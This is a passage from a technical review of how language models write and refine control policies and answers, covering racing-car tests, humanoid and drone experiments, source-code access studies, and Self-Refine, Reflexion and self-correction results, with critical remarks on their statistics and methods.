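The redesigned loops scored much higher, with little variation between runs. But the agent changed many things at once, so the totals don't show how much the feedback contributed. Some of the gain came from helper functions, such as one that measures how dirty the river is. When prompts recommended taking turns but there was no helper function for it, the resulting policies mentioned taking turns but didn't do it.

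GEPA had also done worse than direct revision in the first study, where it used Gemini and scored 3.45 in Gathering and 0.77 in Cleanup. Gallego compares these scores with the 4.59 and 2.75 that direct revision reached with the social measures. GEPA received only the reward, so the fairer comparison is with direct revision using the reward alone, which scored 4.58 and 1.79. Those scores are still higher than GEPA's, but the Cleanup score is 2.3 times as high instead of 3.6 times. In Gathering, GEPA scored below Gemini's zero-shot average of 3.71.

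The feedback that the agent wrote contained diagnoses and instructions as well as measures. In one run, if the worst-off agent lost points overall, the prompt displayed a "fairness alert" that the agents weren't sharing the cleaning and should rotate. The model revising the policy therefore no longer had to diagnose this fault or find a remedy. In another run, once efficiency reached 2.5, the prompt instructed the model to make at most one small change or return the program as it was.

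The agent's 46 discarded edits help explain why it was so protective. Gallego attributes 11 of them to revision that went on too long and spoiled a working policy, 8 to overly detailed advice and 4 to excessive feedback. Richer feedback can therefore hurt, at least when it is long or encourages the model to overcorrect.

The scores were also noisy. In one case, the same set-up gave the worst-off agent a return of 295 on one set of starting states and 100 on another. The language-model agent responded by raising the number of test episodes from five, the number used in Gallego's first study, to twelve.

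What counts as a fault also depends on the goal. In half of the Cleanup runs the agent tried to raise efficiency, and in the other half it tried to raise the return of the worst-off agent. With Gemini, the efficiency runs led to permanent cleaners, while the runs for the worst-off agent led to policies in which everyone took turns:

| Goal | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
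| Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

The average return is almost the same in both rows. A permanent cleaning role leaves one agent hundreds of points worse off, but it isn't maladaptive if the task is to maximise the average. In that case, a low equality score doesn't mean that anything needs fixing. The highest efficiency of any run in the follow-up, 3.25, came from a policy in which the lowest-numbered agents did all the routine cleaning.

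## A racing car: checking rules with generated tests

Gallego chose his four measures in advance and used them for every program. In *Iterative Policy Structure Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the model write new measurements for each policy. The model reads the policy, lists how a car following it should behave, and writes Python tests that check the full record of a drive for that behavior.

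### Rules from the model, numbers from a driver

The task is a racing game with a new track in every episode. Under the scoring in Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, a car earns 1,000 points in total for reaching every tile of the track and loses 0.1 points per frame. A car that covers the whole track in 1,000 frames therefore scores 900.

The policy receives the positions of the next 12 tiles, the car's speed, heading and rate of turn, and a reading from each wheel. It sets the steering, accelerator and brake. The task description explains these quantities but not how the car responds to the controls.

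From this description, GPT-5-mini writes a structure, which is a program whose steps have names but whose numbers are still open. Part of one might be:

speed error = target speed − speed

throttle = gain × speed error

The model can supply the rule that a driver below the target speed should accelerate, but not the target speed or how hard to press the pedal. Imitation learning sets these numbers by adjusting them until the policy's actions match, as closely as its structure allows, those of a person who drove the car once with a joystick. Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, had also needed a human expert to explain the strategy in words.

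Each round of refinement then has four steps:

1. The model reads the program and the column names of the log, but none of the numbers in it. It writes down what it expects to see and a test for each expectation.
2. The policy drives for up to 1,000 steps. The log records every observation, action and named intermediate value.
3. A Python interpreter runs the tests on the whole log.
4. The model reads the results and either rewrites the structure, asks for more tests or stops. Imitation learning then fits the numbers of any new structure from the same demonstration.

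In three rounds on the racing task, the model wrote 13, 10 and 10 tests.

### Eleven steps out of 74

One expectation was that a car off the track should steer back towards the centre. The first structure already had a term for steering to the centre, so a reader might have assumed that the program covered this case.

The test counted how often the car steered back towards the centre line when it was off the track, meaning more than half a track's width from that line. The car was off the track for 74 of 1,000 steps and steered towards the centre in only 11 of them (14.9%). The other steering terms were evidently outweighing the centring term when the car was off the track.

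The model kept all the terms and made the centring one stronger off the track:

new centring = old centring × (1 + recovery strength × distance beyond the edge)

The distance beyond the edge is zero while the car is on the track, so nothing changes. Once the car leaves the track, the pull towards the centre grows with that distance.

The test is a little crude, because a car already heading back at a steep angle should steer the other way to straighten up. Even an excellent driver would therefore score below 100%, but 14.9% is low enough to justify a closer look.

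The new rule also has a number to fit, the recovery strength, but the demonstration may not help to fit it. If the driver never left the track, the distance beyond the edge was always zero, and any recovery strength would match the driver's actions equally well. Imitation learning would then leave the number at the value the model first set.

It is hard to tell how much this rule contributed, because Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the revised policy steered back to the centre. Their list of the refined policy's strategies doesn't include off-track recovery either, although they may have counted it as centring.

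### A fault in one coefficient

The named values are most useful when a program computes what it was meant to compute and still behaves badly. The first racing structure was supposed to lower the target speed when the wheels slipped. Two tests checked this rule.

One test recalculated the target speed from its inputs and compared it with the logged value. They agreed to about seven decimal places, so the arithmetic was correct. The other test checked the sign of the slip coefficient, which should have been negative but was +0.173, so more slip led to a higher target speed. The two results narrowed the fault to one coefficient and the quantity it multiplied.

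Correcting it took three revisions:

| Round | What the program used as slip | Fitted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average wheel reading | +0.173 |
| 1 | Average wheel reading minus the car's speed | +3.837 |
| 2 | The same difference, but never below zero | +6.608 |
| 3 | A compressed version of this, with positive coefficients ruled out | −0.004 |

After the first test, the model correctly identified the average wheel reading as mostly a measure of the car's speed. But the better measures of slip also got positive coefficients. A likely reason is that the car's powerful rear-wheel drive makes its wheels spin when the driver accelerates hard, so imitation learning associates slip with acceleration.

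After the last revision, the sign test can't fail, because the program no longer allows a positive number. The final coefficient is close to zero, which may mean that the rule now has very little effect, though the compression also changed the scale of the slip measure.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) describes a similar fault that took longer to find. A model was writing programs for a cube-stacking robot arm, using camera images and a short log instead of tests on named values. Six revisions of the arm's movements left the success rate at 0% before the model found a wrong sign in the formula that converts camera pixels to positions. Correcting the sign raised the success rate to 33%, and later changes raised it to 91%. The model traced the remaining failures to the gripper knocking the lower cube while placing the upper one, but never found a way to avoid this.

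Generated tests have a weakness too, because they depend on the model's expectations. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not anticipate every failure. Its expectations could also be wrong. Qwen2.5 got the basic principle of pole balancing backwards, and a test based on its reversed version would have failed a good policy.

### Results on the track and at the door

The table gives average returns over ten random seeds. A reset is the start of a new episode, and the reset counts include resets used for refinement.

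| Policy | Model calls | Resets | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | – | 871.0 |
| First structure, imitation only | 1 | 0 | 766.5 |
| Refined structure, imitation only | 9 | 4 | 882.0 |
| First structure, some reinforcement learning | 1 | 400 | 657.0 |
| First structure, more reinforcement learning | 1 | 2,000 | 901.1 |
| Refined structure, some reinforcement learning | 9 | 404 | 900.5 |

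If a car uses all 1,000 steps, a return of 766.5 means it covered about 87% of the track, and a return of 882.0 means it covered about 98%. The difference is statistically significant (p about 0.007). But Zhu and colleagues describe only one sequence of revisions in detail. If all ten seeds used the structure from that sequence, the p-value shows that this structure was better than the first one. It does not show that another run of the loop would do as well.

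The refined structure also needed much less training. Reinforcement learning, which here adjusts only the numbers, brought it to 900.5 after 404 resets and the first structure to 901.1 after 2,000.

In the second task, a robot arm had to pull a door open after a single demonstration by a motion planner. The first structure assumed straight-line motion, and the arm drifted upwards. After the next revision, the arm curved towards the handle but didn't pull it, and after a later one it did both. The handle's closest distance to its target improved by about 80% (p < 0.0001), including on door positions that weren't in the demonstration.

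### Testing the numbers or reading them

Zhu and colleagues also compared three kinds of feedback on the racing task. With test results, the return stayed above 839 through all four revisions. When the model read the entire table of numbers, the return fell to 415.4 at the second revision before recovering. When the model got no feedback from the drive and was asked only to improve the structure, the return collapsed.

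The last condition helps show whether the model diagnosed the policy's faults. The loop keeps every revision, whatever it scores, and the printed revision prompt contains test results but no return, so selection can't explain the improvement. Rewriting alone can't explain it either, because rewriting without evidence made the policy worse. The model must have used something in the test results. This is stronger evidence of diagnosis than a rising score, although luck could still explain part of the difference because the comparison uses single revision sequences.

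The tests also used about half as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) in total as the table did. They needed 26,000 input tokens, compared with 110,000 for the table, but writing them roughly doubled the output, to 37,500 tokens.

Given how often Qwen2.5 misread 20 steps of pole balancing, it's no surprise that 1,000 steps of driving caused trouble. But tests aren't always better than reading. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, gave models multiple-choice questions about series of numbers:

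| Model | Reads the numbers | Queries them with code | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.3% | 70.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 63.5% | 56.4% | 68.1% |

Code alone helped the stronger model and hurt the weaker one, and both did best with code and raw numbers together. In about a quarter of the code-only answers, the model had a reasonable strategy but chose an unsuitable method or threshold, then trusted the result. *TimeSage-MT* (2026) more clearly supports using code, because even leading models often made up figures without it. Zhu and colleagues didn't try giving the model both its test results and a sample of the table, which might have worked better than either alone.

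### A structure at odds with its demonstration

The first structure eventually reached a return of 901.1 without any change to its rules. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it was inconsistent with the demonstration rather than wrong in itself. They use the same idea to explain why 400 resets of reinforcement learning lowered its return from 766.5 to 657.0. In their account, imitation had left the policy's numbers at a point where small changes lowered the return, and training had to undo them before the policy could improve.

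In their example of how such a conflict can arise, a model includes a term that corrects spins by steering against the car's rotation. In a sharp bend, however, a good driver steers in the direction the car is turning. Fitting the term to that driver's actions can give it a value that makes the car weave, though a different value would steady it.

This makes it harder to say whether a rule is maladaptive. Deleting the term and rerunning the episodes would show that the term does harm with its fitted value, but the same test might show that it helps after more training. The test evaluates the rule together with its values, so a loop that removes a "bad" rule from a structure like this may be removing a reasonable rule whose values couldn't be fitted from this driver's data.

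The score of 901.1 also does not show that every rule in the first structure is sound. Reinforcement learning can shrink a coefficient until its term hardly affects the car, which effectively deletes the rule while leaving it in the program. Someone would have to look at the trained coefficients to find out whether this happened.

### MLES: thousands of calls, and a test of reflection

Zhu and colleagues compare their method with MLES, the evolutionary search by Hu and colleagues. MLES keeps a pool of the 16 best policies and usually picks higher-scoring ones as parents for new policies. It sometimes prompts the model to write a new strategy and sometimes to repair a policy after looking at an image of how that policy behaved.

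In Zhu and colleagues' tests, MLES scored 847.1 after 2,016 model calls and 8,064 resets, while the refined structure scored 882.0 after nine calls and four resets. With only 16 calls, MLES scored 240.0. The comparison is uneven because MLES had no demonstration and the model had to choose every number itself. The 16-call version was probably only the first pool of policies, before any had been improved.

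MLES may not need 2,000 calls either. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, which use a different scoring scale and camera images as input, GPT-4o-mini scored 98.07 out of 100 after 2,000 calls, and GPT-5-mini matched that after 346. The GPT-4o-mini calls cost about 42 cents in total, so the thousands of resets may cost more, especially on a real machine.

Hu and colleagues also ran something that is rare in this field, a direct test of written reflection. The task was landing a simulated spacecraft. They gave the model the same image of a policy's behaviour with and without an instruction to describe and analyse it before revising:

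| Prompt | Average gain across the pool | Gain in the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 19.43% | 1.18% |
| Image, no request for analysis | 20.21% | 2.37% |
| Image and request for analysis | 24.55% | 4.39% |

By both measures, asking for the analysis added more than the image did. The experiment covered five starting pools with five repeats each, but Hu and colleagues give no margins of error. They also took the pools from an earlier MLES run, just before it made large improvements, and this choice may have favoured MLES's usual prompt.

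### HuGo: keeping only the edits that help

A loop that accepts every revision can lose half its score in one step, as happened with the version that read the whole table. *HuGo* has a safeguard against this. The model writes a program that directs a humanoid robot, while a separate, fixed controller moves the joints. The loop tests the program from 100 starting positions and picks out a failed run. The model writes code to analyse the full record, as in the racing study, and also looks at ten video frames.

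The model then proposes a small edit instead of a new program. The loop keeps the edit if the success rate rises. Otherwise, it discards the edit but records it, along with its success rate and what went wrong, so that the model can try something else. The loop clears this record once an edit succeeds. Refinement stops after three failures in a row.

These are the success rates on 100 new starting positions, for the best of ten independently written policies, with two different joint controllers:

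| Task | Controller trained for the study | SONIC, an existing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pass under low gates | 100% → 100% | not tested |
| Pass through narrow gates | 67% → 96% | 66% → 98% |
| Push a button | 74% → 80% | 49% → 86% |
| Push a box to a target | 49% → 89% | 46% → 62% |
| Lift a box | 45% → 76% | 11% → 25% |

Because the final test used new positions, lucky edits on the original 100 can't account for the gains.

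The loop also worked on a physical robot. One button-pushing program succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% on the robot, because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. Edits that moved the target further in and made the hand press for longer raised the success rate to 50%, then 60%, then 90%.

Each of those figures comes from ten trials, a small number for deciding whether an edit helped. A policy that succeeds half the time has about a 38% chance of succeeding in at least six of ten trials, so the rise from 50% to 60% could have been luck. In *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026), GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of robot policies and decided whether to keep each change. In 13 of the sessions, it rejected 12 final edits and kept one, but even that one brought no significant gain on new tests.

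Accepting only improvements doesn't help if the model never proposes the right edit. In the box-lifting task, the arms often swept against the sides of the box, and with SONIC they pushed it off its stand. The model detected that the box was being pushed off but didn't attribute this to the path of the arms, so none of its edits changed that path. When the researchers added a short hint about the geometry to the prompt, the success rate with SONIC rose from 24.9% to 72.3%.

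## Stronger models: source code and learning from earlier attempts

An environment's source code specifies what every action does and how the environment computes the score, which is far more information than the hint that fixed HuGo's box-lifting program. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave this code to GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than those in Carvalho and Nolfi's study. They also ran the same tasks without the code.

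### Sixteen tasks with the simulator's code

The model worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can read files, run programs and edit its own work. For each task it wrote a policy in Python, ran it, looked at the scores and episode records, and revised the program. It could use up to 1,600 episodes per task and was not allowed to train a neural network. Zhang and colleagues prompted it to try promising versions for a few dozen episodes, extend the good ones to 100, and submit the version with the best 100-episode result. They repeated every task three times.

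The tasks came from four public collections: battles in the strategy game StarCraft, where each unit runs its own copy of the program; games of cooperation between simulated particles; the grid puzzles of MiniGrid; and landing a spacecraft or walking on two legs. The policies beat a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on 15 of the 16 tasks. They usually needed far fewer simulated steps to reach a fixed target, too:

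| Task | Target | Faster of two learning algorithms | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 80% wins | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
| DoorKey (MiniGrid) | 80% success | 400,000 | 1,789 |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 210.72 | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Bipedal Walker | 170.72 | 633,333 | 529,773 |

The walking robot is the exception. An episode lasts at most 1,600 steps, so the agent ran at least 331 episodes before it reached the target, even though it could see the source code.

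### The same tasks without the code

In the other condition, the agent had the task description, the interface documentation and the same feedback, but no source code. Access to the source code improved the average score on eight tasks, lowered it slightly on three and made no difference on five.

| Task | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Four MiniGrid puzzles | 100% | 100% |
| StarCraft, 3 units against 5 | 100% | 100% |
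| StarCraft, 8 identical units against 9 | 79.0% | 85.3% |
| StarCraft, 8 mixed units against 9 | 93.0% | 100% |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 291.4 | 289.6 |
| Bipedal Walker | 236.0 | 295.6 |
| Bipedal Walker with obstacles | −28.2 | −13.4 |

On most of these tasks, then, a frontier model could learn by trial what its description left out. The largest difference was on Bipedal Walker, where the three runs without code had a standard deviation of 79, so at least one of them scored about 190 or less. The code may mainly have prevented a bad run, although three runs are too few to be sure.

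The comparison is hard to interpret for two reasons. Its scores come from the same development episodes used to choose which version to submit, and choosing the best of several noisy averages slightly inflates the scores in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues did score some versions on held-out starting states, and hid those results from the agent, but this comparison doesn't use them. More importantly, all 16 tasks are public, and GPT-6 Astra may have memorized their code, as Gemini had memorized the standard maze. If so, the comparison understates how much reading the code helps.

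Access to the source code can also help in ways the success rate doesn't show. In FourRooms, a MiniGrid puzzle, the agent has to find its way through four connected rooms to a goal while seeing only a small area around it. The code shows that each inner wall has exactly one opening, so once a policy has seen the opening, it can treat the rest of that wall as solid. Policies written without the code had to go and check the rest of the wall. Both kinds always reached the goal, but those written with the code took 28.4 moves on average, and those written without it took 34.4.

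The code mattered most when the agent couldn't run anything. In one experiment, it had only recordings of a robot arm doing jobs in a kitchen. The recorded rewards show that the arm finished a job but not which one, which is another case of feedback aliasing. For example, two recordings have the same reward at step 60, but the arm next completes a burner job in one and the kettle job in the other. The code defines when each object counts as done, so the model could label the movements and exclude the burner movements from its kettle examples. On the harder of two sets of recordings, the resulting policies finished all four jobs in 92.3% of episodes, compared with 3.0% without the code.

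Zhang and colleagues also removed the intermediate rewards from some tasks, leaving only the final outcome. With the source code, the agent still won every test battle on three of four StarCraft maps, where the learning algorithm won none. This suggests that source code could help on tasks like NoiseWorld's boards 4 and 5, where feedback revealed nothing until a policy found the hidden sequence. But they did not run this experiment without the code, so the model's prior knowledge of StarCraft could also explain the result.

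### Reading, running, or both

Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, separated reading from trial more sharply. Their 28 simulated tasks involve jobs such as packing, pushing, pouring and sweeping objects. Each method produced five programs per task, and each finished program then faced 100 new arrangements of the objects. These are the success rates averaged over all 28 tasks:

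| Model | Source code | Feedback | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | none, first program only | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | yes | fixed error reports | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5 | no | its own experiments | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | its own experiments | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no | its own experiments | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | yes | its own experiments | 95% |

On these tasks, an agent that could experiment did far better than a model that could only read fixed reports. Part of the gap arose because Opus 5 had no tools and ran with extended thinking off in the first two rows, but both approaches had the same $20 budget. The reports contained an error message or the number of an unsolved case, whereas the agents could decide what they needed to know and write a test for it, such as one measuring how an object moves when pushed.

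Adding the code then helped GPT-6 Astra most on the tasks it hadn't mastered. Success rose from 14% to 42% on a three-dimensional scooping and pouring task, and from 3% to 44% on one of the sweeping tasks. Even when the agent could read the full physics of the many small objects in these tasks, it failed to control them more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested reading alone in a different way. They changed the conditions under which a finished policy had to work, and let the agent revise it once from the source code, without running anything:

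| Change | Old policy | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, whole map visible | 11.3% | 100% |
| Moving obstacles, smaller board with random starts | 18.7% | 100% |
| StarCraft, 8 mixed units against 9, shorter sight | 5.7% | 34.0% |
| StarCraft, 8 identical units against 9, shorter sight | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| StarCraft, 8 identical units against 9, longer sight | 97.7% | 71.3% |
| StarCraft, 27 units against 30 | could not run | 0% |

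In the grid puzzles, the old policies failed mostly because they misread the new format or relied on details of the old board, and the agent could correct these mistakes by reading the code. The outcome of a battle is harder to work out from code because it depends on interactions among many units. In the row for longer sight, the old policy was winning nearly every battle, and the revision made it worse. A loop that ran both versions would have rejected the new one.

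### Two rules for a walking robot

Zhang and colleagues describe one repair to a Bipedal Walker policy in detail. The robot's body moved ahead of its supporting foot before the other leg was in place, and it fell forward. After looking at these falls, the agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22. Two rules used the threshold:

- While the robot stands on one leg, the target angle of the supporting knee increases faster once the forward speed passes the threshold. With the lower value, this starts at a slower speed.
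- While the robot pushes off, a high enough forward speed makes it switch legs. With the lower value, the switch can happen earlier.

In the episode shown after the change, the robot alternates its legs and stays up until the time limit. The edit targets the fault, since both rules now respond sooner when the body gets ahead of the feet. But one episode before the edit and one after can't show how much it contributed to the final score.

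The agent probably drew on more than reasoning about physics to write the first version. The public source file for this environment includes a sample walking controller with a speed constant of 0.29, used in the same two places as in the first version, and a comment beside the constant warns that the robot will fall forward at higher speeds. If Zhang and colleagues left that controller in the copy they supplied, the agent had a draft to work from as well as a description of the world, whereas an agent without the file could only have recalled the controller from training.

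Another revision used no new episodes. In a maze, a policy braked a moving point before a sharp corner and didn't start to turn it until its speed had fallen below 1.10. The agent used recorded movements to work out how far the point travels while braking, then rewrote the rule so that the point turns as soon as it has reached the corner and can stop within the corridor. With the new rule, the point reached the goal in 99 steps instead of 167 from the same starting position.

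### Where the method struggled

Precise continuous control remained difficult. When the agent had only recordings of simulated running and hopping bodies, its policies averaged 59.9 on a scale where 100 is expert level, while the best reinforcement-learning method averaged 80.6. On tasks for a robot hand, they averaged 17.4, half the score of a network that imitated the recordings.

One policy for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body, shows how such a failure can escape notice. The agent couldn't run its candidates, so it compared their actions with the recorded ones, giving most weight to situations that had led to high rewards. The chosen policy had an error of 0.0727 on this measure, compared with 0.0858 for a simple baseline. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on held-out starting states, it scored 3.72, and the body ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes. Matching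 the recorded actions in high-reward situations had not produced a policy that could get into those situations. In Hopper, two runs of the same agent chose different recordings to imitate, and their policies scored 45.8 and 12.5.

### First attempts and later ones

Anthropic's robotics tests, by Berman and colleagues, compared how different generations of models improve with practice. The twelve models were Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6+. All of these have since had stronger successors, including the models that Merler, Zhang and their colleagues tested.

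In the simple control tasks, a model either chose each action itself while the simulator was paused, or wrote a Python controller. Most combinations of model and task had 35 trials. Because models may have memorised solutions to pendulum balancing, Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper, a game based on pinball. The score is the time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything, before it drops past the flippers. Hitting the ball as hard as possible works to some extent, but careful, repeated bounces score much higher.

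On TwinFlipper and the pendulum, which both have a natural end point, the average first attempt was about equally good across most models, with Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead of later models. The newer models did better than the older ones on later attempts. The exception was Mythos Preview, whose first attempts at the pendulum were often more robust, so it had less to fix.

Berman and colleagues conclude that newer models learn more from failure, but their chart compares the average first attempt with the average best one. As with Carvalho and Nolfi's best rounds, that difference can come from luck alone, and it is larger for models whose attempts vary more. New attempts made without seeing the earlier results would have tested whether learning explains the difference, but Berman and colleagues report none for these tasks.

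A navigation task gives cleaner evidence. After practice runs, the model plans every command for a four-legged robot from a map of an L-shaped hallway. Every model improved with practice, and Mythos Preview needed only one example to do well. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trials, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues take this to mean that the models were learning one sequence of commands rather than how to plan.

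The learning also seems to depend mostly on recent events. In a separate robot-arm task, Berman and colleagues deleted all of the history except the first ten turns and the last six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than with the full history.

The models' limits were clearer with legged robots. Using Python controllers, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly the full two seconds of the test, but only a few models balanced it stably on the first attempt. When the robot's starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand. No model ever got the 29-joint humanoid up from the floor. More reasoning time made little difference, and it made the newer models worse on the simple control tasks.

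### Do stronger models gain more from feedback?

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPolicyGym*, looked at individual edits. Four agents each had 128 episodes to improve a policy on each of 16 tasks, and the researchers checked every new version on hidden cases. On tasks where a policy needs new parts, such as a memory or a way to find the road in an image, these are the structural edits that produced a new best score:

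| Model | Structural edits | New best scores (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 39 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 132 | 4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrote its policies far more often than the other models did but rarely made progress. On tasks that mostly needed better numerical values, the models' results were much closer, and Opus 4.7's edits succeeded no more often than the weaker models' did. Each model had only one run per task.

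Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic Robotics*, seem to find the opposite. Their models wrote programs for simulated robot arms and revised them after failures on a few training episodes, usually ten, and the weaker models gained more. The table gives success on tasks that depend on remembering earlier events:

| Model | First program | After eight rounds | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
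| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.3% | 70.4% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.5% | 82.9% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6% | 90.4% | 62% |

Most of the disagreement disappears in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. All three models eliminated roughly 60% of their failures, and Opus 5.5 gained fewer points because it had fewer failures to fix. The programs could also call ready-made tools for detecting objects and a trained controller for moving the arm, so the weaker models didn't have to invent those parts. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, they had to invent such parts themselves, and they fell behind at that step.

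### Errors that remain

A better task description leaves the model less to guess. In one of Lai and colleagues' tasks, the description left out a fact, as it did with the torque sign in the pendulum experiment: the robot's right is on the left of the camera image. A model directing the robot step by step never succeeded until the researchers added a short note about this, after which it succeeded 98% of the time. A stronger model, by contrast, guesses better and designs better experiments when a fact is missing, and more of its edits help.

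Neither one stops a model from making a working policy worse. Lai and colleagues' loop normally accepts a revision only if it raises success on the training episodes without breaking much that already worked. When they switched this check off, GPT-6 Astra's revisions lowered success on new episodes of a two-armed robot benchmark. In Wang and colleagues' racing task, GPT-5.5 removed a small correction because one case improved without it, then put it back when results got worse elsewhere. The model could detect this harmful edit itself only because it had episodes left to run.

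Stronger models also still misread the world. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports tests by the company Andon Labs in which newer models wrote software for a drone that finds and follows a person in an office. Claude Fable 5, the best of 15 models, matched or beat the reference software on four of five sub-tasks in its best runs, but on only three on average. It built its own rough simulation to catch bugs before submitting a program. But it failed the fifth sub-task, turning video of the office into a 3D model, and it steered the real drone into a wall that its map showed as a doorway.

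## Answers, reasoning and prompts: refinement without a simulator

An email or an answer to a history question has no equivalent of the wall that showed the drone's map was wrong, so something else has to judge the draft. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), the model that wrote the draft also judges it. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent writes a lesson after each failed attempt and reads it before the next one.

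Two methods revise the text that a model reads before it starts work. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites prompts, and *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) builds up a list of rules that the agent takes from one task to the next.

| Method | What judges the result | What changes | What the model keeps | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and Nolfi's loop | A simulator | A program | Recent and best strategies, with scores | After a set number of rounds, up to 100 on CartPole |
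| Self-Refine | The model itself | One answer | Every draft of that answer and its criticism | When the model finds nothing to fix, or after four rounds |
| Reflexion | A fixed rule, the right answer, or tests the model wrote | The next attempt at the same task | The last one to three lessons | When an attempt passes, or after a set number of attempts |
| GEPA | A score with written comments | A prompt | A pool of prompts, scored on each example | When the budget of runs is used up |
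| Meta-Policy Reflexion | Success or failure at the task | A list of rules | Every rule, for all later tasks | After five training rounds |

Self-Refine revises text such as an email, which isn't a policy because it doesn't choose actions. The other methods revise at least part of a policy. Shinn and colleagues, for example, treat the stored lessons and the frozen model together as the policy.

### A model reviews its own draft

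Self-Refine has one prompt for writing a draft, one for criticising it and one for rewriting it. The same model answers all three:

next draft = M(rewriting prompt, task, all earlier drafts and criticisms)

The prompts contain examples of useful criticism, which points to a particular phrase or line and names a change. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The criticism is that the loop is slow and should be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the next draft uses.

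These are some of the results for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model:

| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Working up to 30 given concepts into a text | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making a program faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The two conversation scores add up to 100, as they do for the other models, so they appear to be shares of a head-to-head vote between the draft and the revision.

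Refinement barely improved any model's maths results. ChatGPT got about 75% of the problems right at first, but when it reviewed its answers, it said that everything looked good for 94% of them. It therefore approved wrong answers to at least 19% of the problems. When Madaan and colleagues had an outside source tell the model that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five percentage points.

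They also compared rewriting with and without written criticism, which was not done in the grid-world and steel-rolling experiments. For changing the sentiment of a text, the score was 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. For speeding up code, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, in the same order. Criticism therefore helped a lot with sentiment but only a little with code.

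### Gains that came from outside help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied self-correction in which a model revises its answer on its own judgement, without outside feedback from tests, tools or scores. The paper found other explanations for several of the gains that earlier studies had reported.

One problem was a poor first prompt. In the task of writing text that includes up to 30 given concepts, Self-Refine's writing prompt didn't clearly require all of them, but its criticism prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. Huang and colleagues added one sentence to the writing prompt. GPT-3.5 then covered 81.8% of the concepts in its first draft, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after revision. Revising the better draft lowered the figure to 75.1%. Similarly, the loop did better on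 Pendulum when the description stated the sign of the torque, which had been missing.

Another was access to the right answer. Some earlier experiments compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the two matched. Reflexion did this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Huang and colleagues ran two rounds of revision with and without this help:

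| Model and test | First answer | Stops when the answer is right | No outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The common-sense questions have five options each, so the middle column requires very little reasoning. Someone who learns that an answer is wrong and picks another at random has a one in four chance of being right, and then a one in three chance. Half of the wrong answers become right within two rounds:

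75.8 + 24.2 × ½ = 87.9

GPT-3.5 scored 89.7, so guessing could explain nearly all of its gain.

Huang and colleagues also tested a method in which copies of a model debate their answers. As in the grid worlds, the comparison was with repeated sampling, which did better here. With nine answers per maths problem, debate scored 83.0%, while taking the most common of nine independently sampled answers scored 88.2%.

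### The same judgement twice

Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to models' inability to judge their own reasoning reliably. A model reviews its answer using the same knowledge and habits that produced it, so it tends to approve the same errors. Qwen2.5, for example, worked from the backwards principle that a cart should move away from the pole's lean. If it had reviewed its rules, it would probably have applied the same principle again, and only the pole's fall could show that the principle was wrong.

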